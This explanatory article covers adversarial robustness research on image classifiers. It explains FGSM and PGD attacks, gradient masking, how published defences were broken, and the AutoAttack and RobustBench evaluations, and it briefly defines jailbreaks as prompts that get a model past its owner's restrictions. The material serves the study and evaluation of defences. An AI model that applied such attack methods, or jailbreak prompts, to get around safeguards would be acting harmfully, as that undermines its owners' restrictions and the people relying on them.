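# Adversarial robustness methods from image classification and how they transfer to language models

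## Adversarial examples and what the attacker may change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although the right answer has not changed. In the textbook case, an attacker changes the pixel values of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a model that had recognised the object now misidentifies it. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep giving the right answer on such inputs. Between 2013 and 2020, most research on it dealt with image classifiers. This work produced methods for finding adversarial examples, training models on them, and proving that none exist within stated limits. Researchers have since applied these methods to models that read text, including the large language models behind today's chatbots.

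Adversarial examples are older than deep learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces early instances to 1988 and to two 2004 papers on linear spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to construct adversarial examples by following gradients. One group, led by Christian Szegedy at Google, worked on deep networks for images and named the phenomenon.

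### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. A colour image is given to it as a list of numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which researchers usually scale to run from 0 to 1. An image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of these values. A neural network computes the label from them through many layers of simple arithmetic, and the coefficients in that arithmetic are its parameters.

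Training finds good parameters by reducing a loss, a number that is low when the network gives high probability to the right label and high when it does not. The gradient of the loss is a list of how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases slightly. Training computes the gradient on a batch of examples, moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

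The calculus used to train a network can also be used to attack it. With the parameters held fixed, an attacker can compute the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel value, which shows which pixels to brighten and which to darken to make the network do worse. Anyone with access to the parameters of a model trained by gradient descent can similarly compute which changes to its input would increase its loss.

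### The 2013 result

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change r to an image x, measured by Euclidean length, that makes a network give x + r a chosen wrong label while every pixel stays within its valid range. This problem is too hard to solve exactly when the network is deep, so they used a standard optimiser to minimise a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss for the wrong label. For every network they studied, they found altered images that were hard to tell from the originals by eye.

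The direction of a change to an image mattered far more than its size, which suggests that the networks were not simply fragile to any disturbance. On MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1. This left the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero.

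The altered images also transfer between networks. A large share of the images constructed against one network fooled networks with other settings, and even networks trained on a different half of the training data. An attacker can therefore construct an image on their own network and use it against somebody else's.

### The robust objective

Ordinary training tries to solve

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) ]

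Here x is an input, y its correct label, θ the parameters and L the loss. E stands for the average over examples (x, y) from the data distribution, which in practice means the average over the training set. The developer looks for the θ that makes this average as low as possible. The robust objective adds one thing:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the perturbation, the list of numbers that the attacker adds to the pixels, and Δ is the set of perturbations that the attacker may choose from. The perturbation set of x contains every input x + δ with δ in Δ. The inner maximum is the worst-case loss, the model's highest loss on any input in that set. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) described training on adversarial examples as minimising the worst-case error or as learning to play a game against an adversary.

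The formula makes three assumptions that are easy to miss. The label is still y after the input becomes x + δ, so the formula assumes that nothing in Δ changes the right answer. The maximum is inside the minimum, so the attacker chooses δ already knowing θ. The maximum is also inside the average, so the attacker can choose a different δ for each image. A weaker attacker, who must use a single δ for all images, can still succeed. Vassilev and colleagues describe research on "universal" perturbations, in which one small pattern causes errors on most images.

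The inner maximum is the hard part. For one simple model it has an exact answer, which Goodfellow and colleagues used to build intuition. Logistic regression with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, computes a weighted sum w·x + b and goes by its sign. Its ordinary loss is log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))). Suppose the attacker may move each pixel by at most ε. The best move is to shift every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction hurts, and each shift costs the classifier ε times the absolute value of that pixel's weight. Adding these up gives ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, and the worst-case loss is

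log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖₁))

(The formula as printed in the paper multiplies the penalty by y too, which is right only for the label +1.)

Tiny changes do so much damage partly because their effects add up across pixels. If a linear model has n input pixels and an average absolute weight of m, an attacker who changes each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the weighted sum by εmn. This shift grows with the number of pixels, although no single pixel changes by more than ε. Random noise has an expected effect of zero because it pushes the sum up about as often as down. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, a logistic regression that tells 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on clean digits and 99% under this attack with ε = 0.25.

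Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks fail for the same reason, because their designers keep them close to linear to make them easy to train. This argument is plausible but not settled. Vassilev and colleagues mention another explanation, that models rely on features which predict the label well but do not match human perception. The robust objective is the same under either explanation. A deep network has no formula like the one above for the inner maximum, so we have to search for it or bound it.

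### Norm balls

What counts as an adversarial example depends on Δ, the set of allowed perturbations. Most work on images takes Δ to be a norm ball, which contains every perturbation whose size is at most ε, the perturbation budget. Four measures of size are common, and they behave quite differently on the 32-by-32 colour picture with its 3,072 values.

- The ℓ∞ ball limits the largest single change, so that |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every value i. With ε = 8/255 the attacker may shift all 3,072 values at once, but none by more than 8 of the 255 steps between dark and full brightness.
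- The ℓ2 ball limits the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With ε = 0.5 the attacker may change one value by half its range, or all of them by about 0.009, a little over two steps each.
- The ℓ1 ball limits the sum of the absolute changes. With ε = 12 the attacker may switch twelve values from 0 to 1, or move every value by about one step.
- The ℓ0 ball limits how many values change at all and puts no limit on how much. With a budget of 3 the attacker may repaint one pixel in any colour. (A count of this kind is not strictly a norm, but the literature treats it as one.)

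A perturbation budget is meaningful only when its norm is specified. On a 32×32 color image, a perturbation that uses the whole ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on every value has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Changing a single value by 0.5 fits the ℓ2 budget but is about 16 times the ℓ∞ budget. Each budget allows perturbations that the other forbids, so a proof of robustness under one does not establish robustness under the other.

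Restricting the attacker to a small ball around the original image lets researchers assume that the correct label is unchanged without asking a human to check. Szegedy and colleagues started from the assumption that an imperceptibly small change does not normally alter what an image shows, and Goodfellow and colleagues gave a physical justification for it. Digital images often store 8 bits per value, which discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not respond to changes smaller than that. In their best-known demonstration, on a network called GoogLeNet, ε was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of the encoding. Balls are also convenient to compute with, as the logistic regression shows.

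The argument from precision justifies only very small perturbations, and researchers soon used larger ones. The ε of 0.25 for MNIST is about 64 grey levels. Goodfellow and colleagues instead justified it by the nature of this dataset, in which each pixel roughly encodes ink or no ink and people can still read the digits after such a change. That justification fails at an ε of 0.5, because the attacker can then turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can label them all correctly. Researchers therefore have to choose ε by looking at the data, and a model's accuracy on digits at one ε does not carry over directly to photographs.

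### What a norm ball leaves out

A ball contains inputs that are close in pixel values, but many changes that preserve the right answer produce large differences in those values. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes many pixels substantially, though a person still sees the same dog. A sticker completely changes a small area of the image, and new content, such as a second object at the edge of the frame, does the same to a larger area.

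Attackers do use such changes. Vassilev and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers put black and white stickers on road signs to evade a sign classifier, and others in which a printed pair of spectacle frames misled face recognition. They also report on a commercial system that uses images to detect phishing pages. Among 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain, analysts identified 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking and blurring pictures, without any optimisation. This single case study doesn't show how often attackers elsewhere use gradients, but it suggests that the field's standard budget of 8/255 leaves out changes that real attackers make.

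The norm ball is still useful because it is a small part of the larger problem that researchers can check. A model that fails inside it can hardly be robust in any wider sense, though one that succeeds may still be fooled by stickers. Text has no such ball, since words are discrete and changing one can change the meaning, so researchers on text classifiers have had to define their perturbation sets in other ways.

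### Knowledge, goal and timing

A threat model specifies what the attacker may change, by how much, with what knowledge and for what purpose. Δ specifies the first two. The NIST taxonomy is the closest thing to a common vocabulary for the attacker's knowledge and goals, and it is being revised. The draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* published on November 9 (Hamin et al., 2026) is still organized by type of method, stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. According to NIST's bulletin announcing the draft (NIST, 2026), the new edition concentrates on agentic systems, meaning software that takes actions on its own towards a goal, and indexes attacks on them separately. Comments are open until December 18. The March 2025 edition is the latest final version, and its definitions are the ones to use in the meantime.

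Its glossary defines an adversarial example as a modified test input that induces "misclassification or misbehavior" in a deployed model. This is broader than the usual definition in the image literature because it doesn't require the change to be small or the right answer to stay the same. The broader definition is useful for chatbots, where there is often no single correct label against which to judge misbehaviour.

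Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers by how much they know about the system. White-box attackers know it fully, including its architecture and training data, while black-box attackers know little or nothing and can at most send queries and read the replies. Gray-box attackers fall between these and may, for example, know the architecture but not the parameters. Some black-box services return a confidence score for each label, and others return only the label, which gives an attacker less information but is often still enough. Recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, and the transfer that Szegedy and colleagues observed allows an attacker to prepare the image without querying the target at all. White-box access is a very strong assumption, but researchers make it to learn how a model performs against the worst-case adversary, and because secrecy about the parameters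 is a weak basis for a defence.

In the image literature, the attacker's goal is nearly always a wrong label. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. The robust objective describes this case, since its attacker only has to raise the loss on the correct label. A targeted attack must produce a particular label the attacker chose, which is harder. NIST classifies both as integrity violations and separates them from attacks on availability (making the system slow or useless) and on privacy (extracting its training data or parameters). For generative models, NIST adds a misuse category, in which the attacker gets around restrictions the owner has placed on the model's outputs. This category includes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce what it was trained to refuse. The attacker is then the person typing the prompt, which is rarely the case in the image examples.

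An attack's timing can mean the stage of the model's life at which it happens or whether the attacker moves after the defender. An attacker who tampers with the training data is poisoning the model, whereas the attacker in the robust objective only alters inputs after deployment, which NIST calls evasion. This attacker also moves last, choosing δ with full knowledge of θ. In many published tests, however, researchers built a defence and then ran attacks that predated it. Adaptive attacks are designed for a particular defence, so the attacker again moves last. Vassilev and colleagues cite one team that used adaptive attacks to get past 13 published defences and another that bypassed 10 methods for detecting adversarial examples.

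### What each method assumes

Methods from image classification assume different attackers, and two of them do not model an attacker who changes single inputs. Both are forms of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which minimises the expected loss under the worst data distribution in a stated set. Wasserstein DRO measures the distance between two distributions by the smallest movement of probability that turns one into the other, counting both how much moves and how far. The limit therefore applies to the dataset as a whole, so some inputs may move a long way if others move little or not at all, whereas a norm ball sets the same limit for each input separately. Group DRO leaves the inputs unchanged and assumes that the data fall into known groups, such as photographs from different hospitals, whose proportions may shift.

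| Method | What may change | What the user gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM (fast gradient sign method), a one-step search | Each input, within an ℓ∞ ball | Bad inputs, if the search finds any; no proof |
| Training with PGD (projected gradient descent), a many-step search | Each input, within a norm ball, usually ℓ∞ or ℓ2 | A model that resists the search; no proof |
| TRADES, training that weighs clean accuracy against stability | Each input, within a norm ball | A model that resists the search; no proof |
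| Convex relaxations | Each input, within a norm ball | A proof for each input on which the method succeeds |
| Gaussian smoothing, a vote over noisy copies of the input | Each input, within an ℓ2 ball | A guarantee for each certified input that holds with high probability |
| Wasserstein DRO | The data distribution, within a ball around the training data | Under some conditions, a bound on the average loss; none for a single input |
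| Group DRO | The mixture of known groups | Low loss on the worst of the known groups; nothing for groups outside the list |

The rows do not form a ranking. An ℓ∞ proof is of little use to a hospital that worries about patients from a new region, nor does group DRO help a mail provider much against a determined spammer. Subtracting a figure in one row from a figure in another is also meaningless, even when both papers call what they measure "robustness".

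### Robust accuracy and certified accuracy

When the threat model is a norm ball, the true worst-case accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and would still classify correctly under any change the attacker could make within the budget. This is usually infeasible to compute for a deep network because each picture has far too many altered versions to check, but two other numbers are available.

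Robust accuracy is accuracy under a stated attack. Each time the attack produces an error, the error is real, and the input counts as lost. When the attack fails, an error may still exist that a better search would have found. Robust accuracy can therefore only be too high, never too low. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which a proof exists that no perturbation within the budget changes the label. Every input with a proof is safe. An input without one may be safe as well, since the proof method may have been too coarse to establish it, and so certified accuracy can only be too low. For one model and one perturbation set this gives

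certified accuracy ≤ true worst-case accuracy ≤ robust accuracy

In an invented example, a model is tested on 1,000 images. It misclassifies 100 of them without any attack, and an attack breaks another 350, which leaves a robust accuracy of 55%. A proof method succeeds on 380, so certified accuracy is 38%. The true robust accuracy lies between these two figures, and the 170 images in the gap are undecided. A stronger attack or a tighter proof may settle some of them.

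The upper number has been the less trustworthy of the two in practice. *DeepFool* (2015), which introduced a more precise search for small perturbations, warned that imprecise searches can lead to misleading conclusions about robustness. When an attack is too weak, the error always overestimates the model's robustness. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that looked sound against weak attackers until stronger ones broke them. Interpreting a robust accuracy therefore requires knowing which attack produced it and whether that attack was designed with the defence in mind.

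The certified lower bound on robust accuracy holds only for the stated norm and perturbation budget. With Gaussian smoothing, it applies to the smoothed classifier, which votes over noisy copies of the input, and not to the underlying network. Accuracy under an attack on the underlying network therefore can't serve as the matching upper bound. The smoothing guarantee also has a small probability of being wrong, which the user sets in advance.

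In rare cases, the error rate measured under an attack equals the true worst-case error rate. For the logistic regression on 3s and 7s, the one-step search finds the most damaging perturbation in the ℓ∞ ball, so the 99% error rate at ε = 0.25 is the highest any attacker with that budget could cause on those digits.

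## Searching for the worst input with FGSM and PGD

For a deep network, researchers approximate the inner maximum of the robust objective by searching the perturbation set for an input with a high loss. The two standard searches follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one large step, and projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones. Either search can miss the worst input, and some defences got good results only because the search missed it.

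### One step along the signs of the gradient

Goodfellow and colleagues derived FGSM by treating the loss as a linear function of the pixels near the image x:

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g·δ

Here g is the gradient ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), which gives the slope of the loss for each pixel value, and g·δ is the sum of the products gᵢδᵢ. Only the second term depends on δ, so the attacker needs to make g·δ as large as possible. In an ℓ∞ ball the attacker can maximise each product separately, with δᵢ = ε where the slope is positive and δᵢ = −ε where it is negative. The altered image is

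x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

and the approximation predicts that the loss will rise by ε‖g‖₁. A pixel with a tiny slope moves as far as one with a steep slope, because the ℓ∞ budget does not charge for moving more pixels. An ℓ2 budget does charge for it, so the best step there is ε·g/‖g‖₂, along the gradient itself. Either version needs only one computation of the loss and one of its gradient.

In a linear model, choosing signs from the gradient moves the score much further than choosing them at random. Suppose the model takes a 32 by 32 colour image, which has 3,072 input values, and gives each value a weight of size 0.01. With ε = 8/255, or about 0.0314, the sign step moves the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.0314, which is about 0.96. If the attacker changes every value by the same amount but picks each sign at random, most of the contributions cancel. The typical shift is then √3,072 × 0.01 ×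 0.0314, or about 0.017, which is about 55 times smaller.

Random noise is a poor test of robustness for this reason, and training on it does little to prepare a network for attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with random noise of ±ε added to each pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2% of the images that FGSM produced.

The same network type without the noise misclassified 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. This was a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, tested on the MNIST digits at ε = 0.25. On CIFAR-10, which contains 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, a convolutional version had an error rate of 87.15% at ε = 0.1 on rescaled pixel values. These 2014 results showed that one step, which takes little computation, was enough to make undefended networks misclassify most inputs,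 but not that a network which withstands one step is robust.

### The case against the linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues also took the success of FGSM as evidence that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too close to linear. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected to the argument about dimension. The attacker's shift in the score grows with the number of pixels, but the score itself grows at the same rate if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution. In the example above, a shift of 0.96 changes the prediction only if the original score was within 0.96 of the threshold.

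They checked this on 3s and 7s from MNIST by enlarging the digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplies the number of input dimensions by about 50. A linear classifier had an error rate of 2.7% at both sizes. To make it misclassify 99% of the digits, they needed a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. That is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the extra dimensions did not make the attack easier.

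Their other counterexample is a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Every image has random noise in its left half, and its right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class learned to weigh only the right half. An attacker who follows the classifier's gradient until the label changes has to turn the right half grey, and a person would also place that image between the two classes. Tanay and Griffin admit that the problem is artificial, but it refutes the claim that linearity by itself produces adversarial examples.

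Tanay and Griffin proposed that adversarial vulnerability depends on the position of the decision boundary. Natural images fill only a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values. A boundary can separate the classes well along this surface but tilt so close to it that a short step off the surface crosses the boundary. Training on natural images does little to prevent this, because tilting the boundary along a direction in which the data hardly vary need not affect accuracy. They proved this for linear classifiers, though it remains an analogy for deep networks. In their experiments, stronger regularisation, a penalty on complicated solutions, reduced the tilt.

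Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the linear explanation more directly in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. Many networks are piecewise linear, which means their input space divides into regions and the network is exactly linear within each one. Sotoudeh and Thakur found a way to compute every region that a straight line passes through. If the linear explanation holds in its strict form, an image and its FGSM counterpart should lie in the same region. On networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, the line between them crossed many regions, usually more than a line of the same length in a random direction. The difference was not enormous. On one of the two datasets, the median ratio between the two region counts was 1.36 for an ordinary network.

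The explanation could still hold if neighbouring regions had nearly the same slope. Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line to the altered image and found an average error of more than 250%. They also found that networks trained for robustness had up to five times fewer regions along such lines. The robust networks were therefore more linear, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

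FGSM doesn't depend on the explanation. It succeeds whenever the loss at the end of the step is high enough, even if the approximation misestimates the increase. But if the gradient changes so much within the ball, an attacker has good reason to recompute it along the way.

### Many small steps

PGD does this. It is called descent because it descends on the negative of the loss, which increases the loss. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the standard attack. In an ℓ∞ ball, it works as follows.

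1. Start at a random point in the ball, by adding to each pixel value of x a random number between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point and move every value by a step size α in the direction of its sign.
3. Project the result back into the ball. Any value that has moved more than ε from the original goes back to the nearest allowed value, and so does any value below 0 or above 1.
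4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times and keep the point with the highest loss.
5. Restart from other random points. The image counts as lost if any run ends in a wrong label.

Steps 2 and 3 together are

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

where Π stands for the projection. In an ℓ2 ball the attacker steps along the gradient instead of its signs, and the projection shortens the perturbation to length ε whenever it is longer.

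A loss that depends on a single number shows why PGD takes several steps. Let L(δ) = δ − δ², with δ between −1 and 1. The slope is 1 − 2δ, which is 1 at δ = 0, so FGSM jumps from there to δ = 1. The linear approximation predicts a loss of 1 at that point, but the true loss is 0, the same as at the start. PGD, starting from δ = 0 with steps of 0.25, moves to δ = 0.25, where the loss is 0.1875, and then to δ = 0.5, where the loss reaches its maximum of 0.25. The slope there is zero, so the search stops.

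Starting from δ = −0.6 instead, the same steps reach 0.4 and then alternate between 0.65 and 0.4 forever, with losses of 0.2275 and 0.24. Halving the step size at 0.4 would move the search to 0.525, where the loss is within 0.001 of the maximum. Very large steps fail altogether. With steps of 2, the search lands on 1 after projection and then alternates between −1 and 1.

The step size and number of steps must therefore suit ε. The steps should add up to more than ε, since a search that starts near one edge of the ball may need to reach the other, and each step should be small enough for the search to settle near a maximum. On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of size 0.01. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, they trained with 7 steps of size 2 and tested with 20 steps.

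In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) compared step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε on 43 networks. Steps of ε/4 with momentum, which carries part of the last move into the next, most often gave the lowest robust accuracy. They also found that the loss levels off after a few iterations at most step sizes, so PGD with 1,000 steps is not necessarily a stronger attack than PGD with 50.

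### Where the random starts end up

The loss of a deep network has many local maxima inside the ball, points from which every small move lowers it. PGD stops at one of these, and a much higher one could exist elsewhere. Mądry and colleagues tested this by starting PGD from many random points around the same image. In 20 runs, the loss rose quickly, levelled off, and ended at similar values. For a handful of images, they repeated the search from 100,000 starting points, and the final losses were again close together, with no outliers.

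The runs ended at different points. These were about as far apart as random points in the ball would be, and the directions to them were close to perpendicular. Mądry and colleagues concluded that an attacker who uses only gradients is unlikely to find a much worse input than PGD does. They therefore conjectured that a network robust to PGD is robust to all such attacks, which they called first-order attacks. They acknowledged that isolated higher maxima could still exist.

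Restarts are useful even when they reach similar losses, because a small difference in loss can decide whether the label changes. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, trained on PGD examples, had an accuracy of 95.6% under FGSM and 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD from one start. Accuracy fell to 90.4% with the same 40 steps and 20 restarts, and to 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 restarts. On CIFAR-10, their network's accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps.

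The conjecture has held up fairly well for networks trained in this way. Three years later, Croce and Hein attacked the released CIFAR-10 network with a stronger set of methods and reduced its accuracy from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. They reduced the MNIST network's accuracy from 89.62% to 88.50%, mostly with an attack that uses no gradients. But the original experiments covered only ordinary networks and networks trained on PGD examples, not defences that interfere with the gradient. Against those defences, PGD can overestimate accuracy by 50 percentage points or more.

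### Gradient masking

A defence masks gradients when adversarial examples still exist but following the gradient no longer leads to them. The model then has high robust accuracy against PGD but is easy to fool in other ways.

Rescaling a network's output can have this effect. A classifier computes a raw score for each label, converts the scores to probabilities, and picks the label with the highest one. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability of the right label. If the right label scores 2 and the only other label scores 0, p is about 0.88. Multiplying both scores by 100 leaves every decision the same but lowers the probability of the wrong label to about 10⁻⁸⁷. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds that probability to zero, which makes the computed gradient of the loss zero too. PGD uses the gradient to choose each step, so it stays where it started.

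Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence for which nearly all entries of the gradient were zero. Dividing the scores by a constant alone made PGD work much better. With cross-entropy, their improved version of PGD reduced the network's accuracy only slightly, from 81.30% on clean images to 79.67%. With a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores, it reduced accuracy to 41.16%.

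*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes other ways a defence's design can spoil the gradient. Some defences include an operation such as rounding, which has no useful slope. Others randomise the input or the network, so a gradient computed on one random draw is wrong for the next. Others run a long computation to clean up the image before classifying it, and the gradient vanishes or explodes on its way back through the stages of that computation.

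An attacker can get around each of these. For an operation without a slope, Athalye and colleagues ran the defence unchanged to compute the output, but substituted a similar smooth function when computing the gradient. If the operation returns nearly the same image as its input, the substitute can be the identity function, so the gradient calculation simply skips the operation. For random defences, they averaged the gradient over many draws. For long clean-up computations, they could rewrite the image in terms of other variables that give a usable gradient, though the smooth substitute often worked there too.

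They also listed symptoms that a developer can check for.

- One-step attacks do better than iterated ones. An iterated attack should be at least as strong, so it is probably getting stuck.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones. The white-box attacker knows everything the black-box attacker knows, so extra knowledge should not hurt.
- Attacks with an unlimited budget fail on some images. An attacker who may change every pixel at will can replace the image altogether, and accuracy should fall to zero.
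- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient search finds none. Athalye and colleagues suggested trying 100,000 or more points in the ball.
- A much larger ε doesn't increase the attack's success.

Each of these is strong evidence that the attack is failing, and so that the reported robust accuracy is too high. Their absence is much weaker evidence that the attack is working. Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case, but researchers began to use it as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticised this practice in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, for defences that inject random noise into the network. They argued that a defence may show none of the five symptoms and still depend on gradient masking.

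### The defences of ICLR 2018

To find out how common the problem was, Athalye and colleagues examined the nine papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the nine defenses depended on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, under the threat model stated in each paper.

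| Defence | What spoils the gradient | Accuracy reported in its paper | Accuracy under the new attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | Each pixel value becomes a row of zeros and ones | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations such as image quilting (ImageNet) | Operations without a slope, some of them random | Over 60% for the strongest | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | Randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
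| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | A long clean-up computation by a second network | 46% | 9% |

The rows are not comparable with each other because the datasets and budgets differ. ImageNet contains much larger photographs, in 1,000 classes. The input transformations had an ℓ2 budget, while the other three had an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, about 8/255.

The paper that introduced thermometer encoding contained a warning sign. Images constructed against a different network reduced the defended network's accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack reduced it only to 80%. Under the new attack, the network did worse than one with adversarial training alone. The encoding had weakened the attack that its developers used during training, so the network never learned to withstand a better one.

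Some of the original tests were too weak. Stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off parts of the network, had been tested with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each step and brought its accuracy to 0%. Random resizing had not been tested against an attack over many random choices, which its developers dismissed as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out this attack, and it worked even when they counted it as successful only if the network was wrong in ten tries out of ten.

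The partly broken defense was Defense-GAN, which replaces each MNIST digit with the nearest image a generative network can produce. The attack succeeded on 45% of the digits. The two defenses that did not depend on masking both used networks trained on adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the budget of 0.031. The other kept 15% at about half that budget, close to what its developers had claimed.

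The nine papers came from one year of one conference, and one of them proposed a way to detect adversarial examples rather than a defence. But expert reviewers had accepted all nine, and most of the developers had tried to attack their own work. A single successful attack is enough to refute a defender's claim that none exists, and the developer of a defence has little incentive to look very hard for one.

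### AutoAttack

Athalye and colleagues had to design a new attack for nearly every defence. Croce and Hein wanted a test that anyone could run without choosing settings, so in 2020 they released AutoAttack. It fixes two weaknesses of PGD and adds two attacks that work differently.

The first repair, Auto-PGD (APGD), adjusts the step size automatically, so the user sets only the number of iterations. It starts with steps of 2ε. At set points in the run, it halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if neither the best loss nor the step size has changed since the last check. After each halving, it returns to the best point so far. The large early steps explore the ball, and the smaller later ones climb towards a nearby maximum.

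The other repair is a loss that rescaling can't defeat. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) takes the gap between the score of the right label and the highest score among the wrong ones. It divides this gap by the distance between the highest and third-highest scores overall, and then reverses the sign:

DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the score of the right label, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the right label scores 5 and the next two score 3 and 1, the loss is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 does not change the loss. The loss is positive only when the classifier gives a wrong label.

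AutoAttack has four parts:

- **APGD with cross-entropy** looks for any wrong label.
- **APGD with a targeted form of DLR** tries in turn to reach each of nine wrong labels, the ones that score highest on the original image.
- **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, instead of the highest loss within a fixed budget. It also tries nine labels.
- **Square Attack** is a black-box attack that makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients, so masking does not affect it directly.

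The three white-box attacks run for 100 iterations each. An image counts as misclassified if any of the four attacks succeeds, so the measured robust accuracy is no higher than it would be under the strongest attack alone.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models with no random component. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in eight. For the other model, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and its developers had used an attack with 180 restarts that needed far more computation. Croce and Hein also tested nine models with a random component, averaging gradients over 20 draws, and robust accuracy was lower than reported for all nine.

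Individual attacks in AutoAttack sometimes failed badly. One CIFAR-10 defence had 89.48% robust accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy loss but 0% under APGD with targeted DLR loss. Another defence, k-Winners-Take-All, had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. Of the white-box attacks, FAB did not fool it on a single image and APGD with targeted DLR reduced its accuracy to 32.34%. Square Attack, which is black-box, reduced it further, to 20.44%, and all four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%. APGD with targeted DLR was the most dependable attack. It was never more than 12 points behind the best one, whereas each of the others was at least 59 points behind on some model.

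Researchers do not always run all four parts. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB because it was much less effective than the other parts on the models under test. Omitting FAB probably makes little difference for networks with ordinary adversarial training, since targeted DLR was nearly always slightly ahead of it on such networks in Croce and Hein's results. It is riskier for a new kind of defence, because FAB found more errors than any other part on three of the defences whose accuracy fell by more than 20 points.

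Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack. A weakness of any fixed test is that developers can, even unintentionally, design defences that resist that particular test.

### RobustBench

The public leaderboard RobustBench has used AutoAttack as its standard test since 2020. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the leaderboard, also restricted which models may enter. For example, classifiers whose gradients are zero are excluded because a standard attack is known to overestimate their robustness. Outsiders were also invited to submit adaptive attacks, especially against models for which AutoAttack's output suggests that its robustness estimate is too high.

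This is a compromise, because adaptive attacks are more reliable but take a great deal of expert time and can't be standardised. According to RobustBench's site, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, the restrictions make it possible to estimate robustness accurately without adaptive attacks. The site's leaderboard from late 2020 provides some support for this. Where a model's developers had found a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack did, the site listed their figure, and the differences were tiny, such as 65.87% against 65.88% for the leader at the time. So for adversarially trained networks, AutoAttack came very close to the best attacks their developers could construct. The comparison doesn't cover models that the restrictions exclude.

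The same leaderboard included an ordinary network for comparison. It classified 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, but 0.00% under AutoAttack with ε = 8/255. Mądry and colleagues' network classified 44.04% correctly under the same attack.

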